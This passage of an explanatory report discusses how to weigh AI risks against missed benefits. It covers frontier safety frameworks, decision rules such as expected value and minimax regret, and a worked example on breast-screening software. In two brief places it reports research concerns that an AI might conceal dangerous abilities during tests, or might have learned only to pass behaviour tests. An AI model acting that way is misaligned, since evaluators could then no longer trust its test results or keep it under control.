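| Risk | Yes | Yes | How often an unchanged system raises a false alarm on a familiar type of scan |
| Uncertainty | Yes | No | Whether the next update will make the system less accurate on older scanners |
| Ambiguity | No, people disagree about what matters | Yes | Whether it is a success to find a tumour that would never have caused harm |
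| Ignorance | No, some are unforeseen | No | An effect that nobody has yet imagined |

The 1983 model suits the condition of risk. A new technology raises many questions under the other three conditions. Research can turn some of these into questions of risk, but it can't do this for questions of ambiguity. Two doctors may accept the same figure for harmless tumours and still disagree about whether finding them helps patients, because one values early warning and the other wants to spare women needless surgery.

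Stirling's distinction between risk and uncertainty is a useful warning against relying too heavily on a single probability. Many statisticians would object to the distinction because they treat a probability as a statement of belief, which an analyst can always give, even for a scenario nobody has seen. Kaplan and Garrick took roughly this position when they asked for the probability that a scenario missing from the analyst's list would happen. Decision-makers do have to act on some view of the odds, but two careful analysts with the same evidence might put the chance of a strange accident at one in a hundred and one in a million. If a report gives only one of those figures, readers cannot see the disagreement.

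Stirling (2014), in *Towards Innovation Democracy*, criticised officials for relying on narrow, quantitative assessments of particular direct risks, often when it is too late to change much. He also warned against treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there is no harm. Officials can make the same mistake about benefits if they conclude from a lack of trials that a technology would have helped nobody.

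Stirling held that a decision not to innovate has its own advantages, drawbacks and uncertainties, and that innovating in one direction usually takes resources from others. In his view, the direction of innovation often matters more than its speed. If a health service spends its whole budget on scan-reading software, it may miss the benefits of a cheaper cancer-prevention programme it could have funded instead. An analysis that compares the software only with today's service would leave those benefits out.

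### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive.

A screening service could cancel a pilot of its new software by sending a letter. Ten years later, with fewer radiologists and a building designed for the smaller staff, it could no longer easily return to its old way of working if it found a serious fault in the software.

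Rapid technological change can leave people little or no time to act on what risk analysis finds. If a technology's effects become clear only after changing course has become too difficult or expensive, people learn about them too late. Rapid adoption makes changing course impractical sooner. Frequent new versions can also delay the findings, because each version partly restarts the study of the technology's effects.

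Pilots and staged releases can reveal a technology's effects earlier. Short contracts, and regular practice for radiologists without AI software, can make it possible to return to the old method for longer. Collingridge favoured decisions that people could later correct. How easily they can do so varies between AI systems. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

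Most accounts of the dilemma focus on harms that appear late, but benefits can appear late too. An official who stops a technology in its first year may never find out what it would have done. The advice to control a technology early is therefore safer when control means a reversible limit than when it means ending the work.

### What AI companies look for

Frontier AI companies have responded with documents such as "safety frameworks" and "preparedness frameworks", which state which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Most rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards, such as being able to give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrasted these with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of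 harm itself. In US aviation, for instance, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were better in principle but AI risk estimates were too unreliable for companies to base decisions on them directly. They advised companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

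That is sensible, but it omits much of the 1983 model. A capability test is close to hazard identification. It shows that a system could help an attacker, but not how many people would try, how many would succeed or how much damage they would do.

AI companies have also changed which dangers they test for. In July 2026, Maynard compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published between 2023 and 2026, and reported the results in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* in his newsletter, Future of Being Human. The documents are dated and archived, so he could see when each company added or dropped a risk.

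Persuasion is his main case. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, rated four kinds of risk from low to critical: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. The second version, in April 2025, dropped persuasion. OpenAI explained that the framework now covered specified severe harms, meaning those that kill or badly injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations, but it published no thresholds for these and committed to no particular response.

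In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference and overlaps heavily with the old category. OpenAI acknowledged that its work on harmful manipulation was exploratory. Maynard found little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the intervening year and concluded that regulators had begun to influence the list.

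Maynard names four filters that determine which risks tend to survive in the frameworks companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Persuasion does poorly on at least the first two. Researchers find it hard to measure how far a chatbot has shifted an election, and the damage may be spread over millions of slightly altered opinions rather than concentrated in a single disaster. Maynard calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it the "safety differential".

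Anyone can check the history of persuasion against the documents, but the filters are an interpretation of what four companies did. They would be more convincing if someone used them to predict which risk a company will drop next. In Future of Being Human's *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable*, Maynard describes directing an AI model, Fable 5, as it drafted an earlier paper on the subject over two days. He checked claims and citations, and later spent three days rewriting the paper himself. Anthropic makes Fable and is one of the four companies in the comparison, so it would help if an independent researcher repeated the selection of documents.

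### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, a research group on AI risk, supported each score with quotations and reasons. Totals ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

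| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They had lists of familiar dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but no defined process for finding others. SaferAI looked for open-ended red teaming, in which testers search for any dangerous behaviour without working from a list. A fixed list helps least with what Stirling calls ignorance, so this is a serious gap for a technology that keeps gaining new abilities.

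All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions.

The scores measure written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore. They also depend partly on the scorers' judgement, and companies have revised their documents since they were scored. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five large companies had published fuller frameworks, though these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. However, a fuller framework can still contain weaker commitments, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index's reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments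 to pause near danger thresholds.

### Do the frameworks count missed benefits?

Considering benefits is different from analysing missed benefits as risks. Koessler and colleagues noted that many frontier companies seemed to weigh harms and benefits to society. They quoted Google's 2018 commitment to go ahead with applications that carried a material risk of harm only where "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and judged this threshold very vague. They also explained that a risk threshold covers only harm, and that benefits usually become the main consideration when someone chooses how much harm to accept.

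That arrangement assigns each danger a category, a test and a threshold, but leaves benefits to the final discussion. Stelling and colleagues likewise defined risk tolerance by the probability and severity of harm, so a company couldn't improve its score on risk tolerance by estimating what patients would lose if it withheld a model. Surveys of experts can also leave out benefits. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated severity from negligible to catastrophic in ten areas, all of them kinds of harm.

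A company's safety team may reasonably leave profitable benefits for the sales department to assess. Benefits that nobody can sell at a profit are the most likely to be overlooked. Stirling observed that biomedical research tends to focus on the illnesses of the rich and on treatment rather than prevention. An AI company might similarly forecast revenue from office software in detail but not assess how its model could help with a neglected disease.

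Using different baselines for harm and benefit can also bias an analysis. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, six companies indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. If a rival's system already helps hackers, the added danger from a similar one may be small, but the added benefit is small too, since customers could get most of the same help from the rival. A company will make release look better than it is if it measures harm against a world with rival models and benefit against a world without them.

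### When harms arrive before benefits

Even a company that gave harms and benefits equal weight might see the harms first. In a July 2026 *Financial Times* column relayed by Mint, John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor argue that an AI system can become dangerous when it succeeds at hacking tasks perhaps half the time. To replace human workers, they argue, it has to be reliable close to 100% of the time, across a wide range of tasks that include dealing with people and the physical world.

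Repetition explains much of the difference. An attacker who succeeds half the time and can try five times has about a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5⁵), if the attempts are independent. A worker often needs every step to go right, so a system that completes each of 20 steps correctly 95% of the time finishes the whole job without error only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To finish without error 99% of the time, it needs to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

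The arithmetic isn't really about good and bad uses, though. Suppose a success is worth g, a failure costs c, and the system succeeds with probability p. An attempt is worth making when

p × g > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (g + c)

An attacker who loses little by failing has a small c and can use an unreliable system. If one missed tumour does a hospital as much harm as 99 correct readings do good, then c = 99g and the software has to be right more than 99% of the time. But a chemist who wants one promising molecule out of a hundred suggestions can also tolerate many failures, as can a programmer whose automatic tests catch bad code. Some attackers can't tolerate failures, because a failed attempt alerts the target. People defending computer systems can also use a half-reliable model to find flaws before an attacker does, although they still have to repair what they find.

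The asymmetry therefore holds for some benefits, mainly those where failure is serious and checking is slow. Where it holds, early records will contain more incidents than improvements, and an analyst who extrapolates from them will underestimate later benefits. An enthusiast can abuse the same argument by claiming every year that the benefits are about to arrive. Forecasts of benefits should include a date and a required level of reliability, so that others can tell when a forecast has failed.

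The benefit lost to a delay also depends on timing. Holding back a system that isn't yet reliable enough for hospitals loses few hospital benefits this year, but stopping the work that would make it reliable postpones all the later benefits.

### Can older methods be adapted?

Probabilistic risk assessment can estimate the chance of an accident that is rare or has never happened. For a nuclear plant, engineers choose an outcome such as damage to the reactor core, trace the sequences of events that could lead to it, and combine the failure rates of the parts involved. They can estimate these rates because they have seen parts such as pumps and valves fail many times.

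*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the method for AI developers and regulators. Assessors start from the system's abilities, its knowledge and what it can reach, such as other software, because starting from a list of well-known dangers would bias the search. They trace pathways between these and harms in society, working in both directions, and write down every assumption. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, each spanning a factor of ten, for example, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

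The method handles a changing hazard better than a one-off study does, because assessors can repeat it for each version and see which assumptions have changed. But Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can break a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as engineers do with a power grid. They liken the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Stelling and colleagues add that an AI system, unlike a faulty valve, might conceal dangerous abilities during tests.

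When observations are scarce, it is reasonable to give probabilities as broad ranges, but multiplying them produces an even broader range. Suppose a pathway has three steps, each with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1 given the one before. The whole pathway then has a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand. For comparison, British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An estimate this wide covers nearly the whole range of possible verdicts. Errors in separate steps may partly cancel out, but not if one mistaken assumption affects all three. Breaking a pathway into steps is more useful for finding where a safeguard would help most, which doesn't require a precise total.

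Other fields also estimate risks without a long record of disasters. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could work well for estimating consequences, because an insurer who knows what a building is worth can price its destruction whatever the cause. It helps less with likelihood, where AI estimates are weakest.

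Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people acknowledge, and that analysts should examine the actual pathways to harm and the assumptions behind precise-looking figures. Where AI helps a criminal commit a familiar kind of fraud, records of past fraud are a good place to start. They are much less help in assessing the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote in September that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on it even over months. Training may have taught models only to do well on tests of whether they behave as intended.

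Estimates of exposure are easier to improve. By tracing pathways, analysts can at least include people who never use the system, such as fraud victims, and developers could count users and uses far more often than a water company surveys its customers. The count still goes out of date, but an analyst can update it without repeating the whole assessment.

The method still largely fails to address ambiguity and ignorance. Assessors can't put a harm in a severity band until someone decides what counts as harm and how much each harm counts. Starting from abilities should reveal dangers that a standard list would miss, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample margin for dangers that nobody foresees. But they can't show how large the margin should be, and a very large one would rule out almost any new technology.

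The published method also assesses only harms, though the mathematics doesn't require this. Assessors could trace a pathway from a model's abilities to an earlier cancer diagnosis, write down their assumptions, and estimate the probability and value of that benefit in bands as broad as those used for harms. Many such estimates would be very wide, including some for benefits that companies now present to the public as near certainties.

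## How can a missed benefit be weighed against a harm?

To decide, someone has to compare the estimated harms and benefits. Decision theorists have several rules for doing this, and different rules can lead to different choices from the same estimates.

In another example with invented numbers, the breast screening service is planning for the next three years. It thinks the scan-reading software has a 0.7 probability of working. If the software works, it will avert 100 deaths a year. If it doesn't, it will cause 150 deaths in a year of full use, after which the service will notice the harm and withdraw the software. The managers could deploy it everywhere now, or run a one-year pilot on a tenth of patients and then extend it to everyone or drop it. They could also wait, which here means carrying on without the software for all three years.

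| Choice | Deaths averted if the software works (0.7) | Deaths averted if it fails (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | +300 | −150 |
| Pilot | +210 | −15 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

(A minus sign means deaths caused. The pilot's 210 consists of 10 in the first year and 100 in each of the next two.)

### What a harm-only analysis recommends

An analyst who lists only harms looks at the last column. Deployment causes 45 deaths on average (0.3 × 150), the pilot causes 4.5 and waiting causes none, so waiting comes out best. Waiting would still come out best if the software were 99% likely to work, because the analyst doesn't count the deaths it would avert.

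People who don't trust the probabilities sometimes use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −150, −15 and 0, so the answer is again to wait. *Policy Learning with New Treatments* (2022) points out that someone using maximin never adopts a new treatment unless it does better than the existing ones in every possible state of the world. Hardly any new medicine could meet that standard. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) adds that someone who uses maximin to choose treatments after a randomised trial ends up ignoring the trial data.

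### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If w(c, s) is the value of choice c when the world is in state s, and p(s) is the probability of that state, then

EV(c) = Σ p(s) × w(c, s)

For the three choices this gives

- deploy: 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 150 = 165
- pilot: 0.7 × 210 − 0.3 × 15 = 142.5
- wait: 0

On expected value the service should deploy now, though the pilot is not far behind.

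The figure of 165 deaths averted is an average, and deployment will either avert 300 deaths or cause 150. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano (2024), in *The value of perfect information for the problem*, repeat an old doubt about using averages for a decision that people make only once, since probability theory describes what happens over many repetitions. A health service can partly answer this doubt because it makes hundreds of decisions under uncertainty and will do better across all of them if it follows the averages. That answer is weaker for a single choice with far higher stakes than the others, and weaker still if one outcome would be ruin, a loss that no later success could make up.

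### Regret and minimax regret

Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same circumstances. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, writes it in a form equivalent to

R(c, s) = max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)

where d runs through all the available choices. If the software works, the best choice was to deploy it, and a service that waited has a regret of 300. If the software fails, the best choice was to wait, and a service that deployed has a regret of 150.

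| Choice | Regret if it works | Regret if it fails | Maximum regret | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0 | 150 | 150 | 45 |
| Pilot | 90 | 15 | 90 | 67.5 |
| Wait | 300 | 0 | 300 | 210 |

Expected regret is the average of the two regrets, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3. The minimax regret rule uses no probabilities. It tells the service to make the largest regret as small as possible:

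choose the c that minimises max over s of R(c, s)

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). On these figures it recommends the pilot, whose maximum regret is 90.

Maximin and minimax regret both judge a choice by its worst case, but only minimax regret counts a missed benefit as a loss. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give another reason to prefer it. If every choice turns out badly in one disastrous scenario, maximin selects whichever choice is slightly less bad there, even if that means giving up large gains in every other scenario. Regret excludes the part of the disaster that no choice could have prevented. In Britain, National Grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", in deciding each year which electricity network reinforcements to start.

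A doctor or drug regulator could adopt a bad new treatment or miss a good one. Manski likes regret because it treats these two mistakes alike. In a conventional medical trial, doctors keep the existing treatment unless the data give strong evidence against it. That protects patients well against the first mistake but less well against the second, and the usual test ignores how large the loss from either would be. When doctors use trial data to choose a treatment, regret is the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by the resulting loss, whichever treatment is wrong.

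Manski also shows that someone who minimises maximum regret will often divide people between two treatments. The same reasoning suggests that a tenth of patients is too small a pilot. With a fraction f of patients in the pilot, the regret is 100 × (1 − f) if the software works and 150 × f if it fails. The maximum regret is lowest, at 60, when the two are equal, which happens at f = 0.4. Maximising expected value never leads to this kind of compromise. Here the expected value, 140 + 25f, rises with the size of the pilot, so it is highest when every patient is included.

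### Why minimax regret is disputed

Leaving out the probabilities makes the result depend heavily on which scenarios the analyst lists. Suppose an optimist on the committee asks for a third scenario, in which the software averts 200 deaths a year. Deployment would then avert 600 deaths over three years and the pilot 420, so the pilot's maximum regret rises to 180. Deployment's stays at 150, so the recommendation changes from the pilot to deployment. This happens whether the new scenario's probability is one in three or one in a million. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who use such rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities may only be replacing them with an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

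Adding an option can also change which choice has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the vendor offers a larger package that also covers younger women, which would avert 370 deaths if the software works and cause 400 if it fails. The maximum regrets are now 150 for deployment, 160 for the pilot, 370 for waiting and 400 for the package. The package would not be chosen, but adding it changes the best choice from the pilot to deployment. Anderson and Zachary note that firms competing for public contracts could exploit this by submitting bids they don't expect to win. Adding an option doesn't change how expected value ranks the others. The package scores 139, and deployment remains the best choice at 165.

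The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. *Econometrics For Decision Making* cites Amartya Sen's reply that obeying such an axiom isn't in itself a sound basis for judging a rule, and concludes that the objection is no reason to dismiss minimax regret. This argument has some merit, because the package changed the result by being the best choice if the software worked, which is relevant to how much the pilot would miss. An option that is never better than all the existing ones can't have this effect. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) develops a version of the rule that stays consistent as data come in, but it too has only a weaker form of independence from unchosen options.

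Anderson and Zachary proved that, with at least three options and under some mild conditions, a regret-based rule whose ranking of any two options never depends on the others is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Removing that dependence therefore means giving up regret as a separate criterion, so minimax regret is most useful as a check on expected value. When the two agree, the probabilities matter less. Here they disagree, so the committee needs to debate the figure of 0.7.

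### Does expected value already include the missed benefit?

Adding probabilities to regret produces a simple result. The average outcome for a service that always knew in advance whether the software would work is

B = 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 0 = 210

and for every choice

expected regret = B − expected value

Expected regret is 210 − 165 = 45 for deployment, 210 − 142.5 = 67.5 for the pilot, and 210 − 0 = 210 for waiting. B, here 210, is the same for every choice, so the choice with the highest expected value always has the lowest expected regret. Anderson and Zachary state the same identity in terms of costs.

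A full expected-value analysis therefore already contains the missed benefit. Waiting scores 165 less than deployment because it misses 210 averted deaths on average and avoids 45 deaths that the software would have caused. An analyst who then subtracts expected regret, in order to "include" the missed benefit, gets these totals:

| Choice | Expected value | Expected value minus expected regret |
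|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 165 | 120 |
| Pilot | 142.5 | 75 |
| Wait | 0 | −210 |

The mistake doubles the gap between deploying and waiting from 165 to 330. Deploying still ranks above waiting, but the error matters when the money has other uses. If a vaccination programme could avert 200 deaths for the same money, the doubled figure would wrongly favour the software.

People who argue for a technology are more likely to double count on one side only, which can also change the ranking. If the chance of success falls to 0.55, the pilot has an expected value of 108.75 and deployment has 97.5, so the pilot is better. But if an enthusiast subtracts the benefits the pilot misses in the first year (0.55 × 90 = 49.5) a second time, the pilot's score falls to 59.25 and deployment appears better.

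Two-sided analysis therefore corrects analyses that list only harms, by adding the benefits once. A full expected-value analysis should already include them. Its readers should check that it does, but they shouldn't then adjust the total for missed benefits, because that would count the same benefits twice.

### How easily does the answer change?

The pilot and deployment differ only in the first year. If the software works, the pilot misses 90 averted deaths. If it fails, the pilot prevents 135 deaths. The pilot therefore has the higher expected value when

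90 × p < 135 × (1 − p), which is the same as p < 0.6

The number of years doesn't appear in this formula. Over thirty years, deployment would avert far more deaths than waiting, but the case for skipping the pilot would be no stronger. A technology's large long-run benefit, which advocates often cite as a reason to hurry, is a reason to adopt it at some point, but the case for skipping a test depends on what the test delays.

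The pilot beats waiting when p is above about 0.07, and deployment beats waiting when p is above about 0.33, so someone who thinks the software will probably fail could still reasonably support a pilot.

Slow withdrawal can also change which option is better. Suppose the service notices the fault after a year but needs a second year to rehire enough radiologists. Failure after full deployment then causes 300 deaths, and the expected value of deployment falls to 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 300 = 120, below the pilot's 142.5. The pilot's value doesn't change, because a service that has moved only a tenth of its patients still has its staff. However, if the service needs both years to notice the fault, a pilot will be just as slow to reveal it. The pilot would have to run for two years, averting 120 deaths in all if the software works and causing 30 if it fails. Its expected value would then be 75, so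 full deployment, at 120, would again be the better choice.

The example also assumes that the pilot's result is always right. With a tenth of patients in the pilot, the service has to distinguish 10 fewer deaths from 15 more, and ordinary variation between years might hide the difference. If the result is wrong one time in ten, the service will sometimes drop good software and sometimes extend bad software to everyone, and the expected value falls from 142.5 to 124. A larger pilot would be less likely to give a wrong result but would expose more women to any fault.

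### When is waiting worth something?

Waiting scored 0 because the service learned nothing and never adopted the software. In practice, people usually wait because they hope to learn something. The most they could gain from learning it is the expected regret of the best choice. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano explain that this equals the expected value of perfect information. For the screening service, it is 45 averted deaths.

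Economists have worked out how to value waiting before a decision that can't be undone. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied the idea to the environment. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide for cost-benefit analysts, explains it with a forest that its owner could clear for farming now or later. A cleared forest can't be brought back, and nobody yet knows how valuable its species are. In the guide's made-up figures, keeping the forest permanently is worth 320 if the species prove valuable and 60 if they don't, while clearing it later is worth 140 in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, deciding today to keep the forest permanently has an expected value of 190, while waiting to find out and then choosing the better option has an expected value of 230. The owner therefore gains 40 by waiting for the information before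 choosing.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar idea for business. A firm that builds a factory it can't resell gives up the chance to wait and see whether prices will rise. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two ideas were equivalent, and stressed that a firm gains nothing by postponing unless it learns something in the meantime. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed that they differ. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value measures what someone who waits gains from learning, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures the net gain from waiting for someone who will learn.

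Traeger's version of the rule is to go ahead now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV

The net present value (NPV) is the gain from acting now compared with never acting. QOV is the quasi-option value. The "simple option value" (SOV) is the value of still being able to act later, even if no information arrives.

Suppose a trial in another country will show within a year whether the scan-reading software works. A service that waits for the result loses the first year's benefit but avoids the risk of failure, so its expected value is 0.7 × 200 = 140. Without the trial, deploying a year late has an expected value of 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 150 = 95. SOV is therefore 95 and QOV is 140 − 95 = 45. Their sum, 140, is less than the NPV of 165, so the service should still deploy now.

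This depends on being able to withdraw the software. If the service could not go back to its old system within the three years, failure would cause 150 deaths in every remaining year.

| | Deploy now | Wait a year and learn | Wait a year, learn nothing, then deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service can withdraw the software after a year | 165 | 140 | 95 |
| The service cannot withdraw it | 75 | 140 | 50 |

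Waiting is the best choice in only one of these cases, when the service can't reverse its decision and information is coming. If no information is coming, waiting is worse than deploying in both rows. The OECD guide likewise says there is "nothing to be gained by delay" if ignorance can't be resolved.

People who call for a delay should be able to say what they expect to learn, from whom and by when. Often the information comes only from using the technology, for instance in a pilot. If every health service waits for another country to run a trial, nobody runs one, and a year later they all face the same decision with the same evidence.

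Delay can do irreversible damage too, as when a cancer becomes untreatable during the wait. The OECD guide describes irreversible losses on both sides of climate policy, where governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions too early or undo the warming from cutting them too late. Since irreversibility by itself doesn't favour caution or speed, an analyst has to compare what each choice would make impossible.

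There is little evidence on how large these option values are in practice. The guide describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more before committing was worth more than 75% of the average amount people would pay. The survey had only 158 participants, and it would be unwise to generalise from either result. In medicine, *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Design and Analysis of Randomized Clinical Trials* describes methods for deciding whether the existing evidence is enough to adopt a treatment and, if it isn't, how large the next trial should be.

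### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline doesn't affect a full expected-value comparison. If the service measures from what it would achieve with perfect knowledge instead of from today, each total falls by 210. Deployment, pilot and waiting then score −45, −67.5 and −210, and the gaps between them stay the same.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal when someone quotes a single loss. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano discuss a textbook case about a company that owns land with a one in four chance of containing oil. It can sell the land for $90,000 or drill at a cost of $100,000, and if it finds oil it makes a profit of $700,000. If it drills and the land is dry, it has lost $100,000 compared with its bank balance beforehand, or $190,000 compared with selling. They suggest that which figure applies depends on whether the manager regards the sale as already settled, with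 the $90,000 "in his pocket".

That may describe how managers feel, but the buyer's offer was real whether or not the manager had started to think of the money as his own. The $190,000 is the right figure to compare when making the decision, while the $100,000 is useful for working out whether the company can pay its bills afterwards.

Waiting, too, scores 0 only if screening stays as good as it is now. If radiologists keep leaving and 20 more women die each year because of it, three years of waiting scores −60 relative to today. The analyst then has to check whether the estimate of 100 deaths averted a year already compares the software with the declining service. If it does, the 100 includes those 20 deaths.

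### How likely is the benefit?

Everything so far depends on the figure of 0.7, which a real service might have taken from a vendor's trial in another country with different scanners. Manski calls exact predictions with weak support "incredible certitude". One form is "wishful extrapolation", in which researchers use untenable assumptions to apply findings beyond the setting they come from. He wants researchers to report a range that the evidence supports, even if it is uncomfortably wide.

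A range of estimates can be enough to make a decision. If the experts' estimates run from 0.65 to 0.8, deployment has the highest expected value throughout that range, so nobody needs to settle on one number. If they run from 0.5 to 0.8, the experts disagree about which option to choose, and the committee should know that before it sees an average.

A two-column table also leaves out the most common disappointment, software that does neither harm nor good. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5, the chance of failure stays at 0.3, and the chance of no effect is 0.2. Deployment now scores 105 and the pilot 100.5, so deployment's lead falls from 22.5 to 4.5. If the chance of success falls to 0.4 and the chance of no effect rises to 0.3, the pilot scores higher, with 79.5 against 75. Forecasters who ask only whether a technology is safe will miss this change, because the probability of harm is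 0.3 in every case.

### Benefits that arrive later

Economists usually give less weight to a benefit the later it arrives. With a yearly discount rate r, a benefit worth b after t years counts today as

b / (1 + r)^t

Discounting barely matters over three years. At 5% a year, deployment falls from 165 to about 155 and the pilot from 142.5 to about 133, but the gap between them doesn't change because they differ only in the first year. Over fifty years, the choice of rate can decide the comparison. A technology that will avert 1,000 deaths fifty years from now counts as averting about 608 today at 1%, and about 87 at 5%.

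Discounting makes sense for money, which people can invest in the meantime. It is harder to justify for lives, since a death in fifty years is no less bad for the person who dies. Some analysts raise the discount rate because distant benefits may never arrive. This counts the same uncertainty twice if they have already multiplied the benefit by the probability that it arrives.

### Benefits with no common unit

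The outcomes in the example are easy to compare because each is a number of deaths. *The Transformation Risk-Benefit Model of Artificial Intelligence* (Fulton, Fulton and colleagues, 2024) has no such common unit. It sorts the benefits and risks of AI into eight categories, such as society, the economy and the environment, and gives examples of each in words. It lists "improve profitability" and "protect human rights" as benefits, but doesn't indicate how much of one is worth how much of the other. Cybercrime is listed among both the benefits and the risks, because AI can help people commit it and fight it. Such a list is useful for checking that nothing is missing, but it can't be used to determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

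Manski, like Mercure and colleagues, leaves society to decide how much weight each outcome gets and asks researchers only to identify which outcomes are possible. He concedes that in practice economists often choose the weights themselves, using some mixture of guesses about society's values, studies of people's preferences and mathematical convenience.

Another approach is to find the weights at which the decision would change. Suppose full deployment is expected to lead to 4,500 more unnecessary biopsies than the pilot and avert 22.5 more deaths, or 200 extra biopsies for each death averted. The committee then only has to decide whether preventing one death outweighs 200 unnecessary biopsies, without agreeing on exactly how bad a biopsy is.

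Even when benefits and harms are both counted in deaths, they may need different weights. Many people think it is worse for a health service to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, for reasons that philosophers dispute. If each death caused by the software counts as k deaths that it fails to prevent, deployment scores 210 − 45k and the pilot 147 − 4.5k. The pilot becomes the better choice once k is above about 1.6, a weight that many doctors and patients would probably accept. Waiting becomes the best choice only if k is above about 33.

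## What do past cases show about holding back and going ahead?

The screening service's table had a number for every choice, including the ones it would reject. In real decisions, people see the results of only the choice they made, so researchers judging a past decision have to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened under a different choice. Some have done this for medicines, a crop and nuclear power stations, and argued that governments held back too much. Researchers studying asbestos and similar hazards have argued that governments acted far too late.

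### The American drug law of 1962

Before 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new medicine in the United States had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was safe, and the FDA had up to 180 days to refuse. Witnesses at Senate hearings complained that firms were promoting expensive drugs that did little good. Then European mothers who had taken thalidomide gave birth to deformed babies. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing law, but the alarm helped a stricter one pass. The new law also required companies to prove that a drug worked, removed the 180-day limit, and let the FDA stop or change trials on patients.

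In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) asked whether patients had gained from the change. He counted new chemical entities, drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

He estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the law by fitting an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. The equation related the number of new drugs to the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. Applied to the later years, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, and he attributed the shortfall of about 25 a year to the law.

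He then put a value on the missing drugs. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, it is the area of a triangle:

surplus = ½ × (highest price anyone would pay − actual price) × quantity

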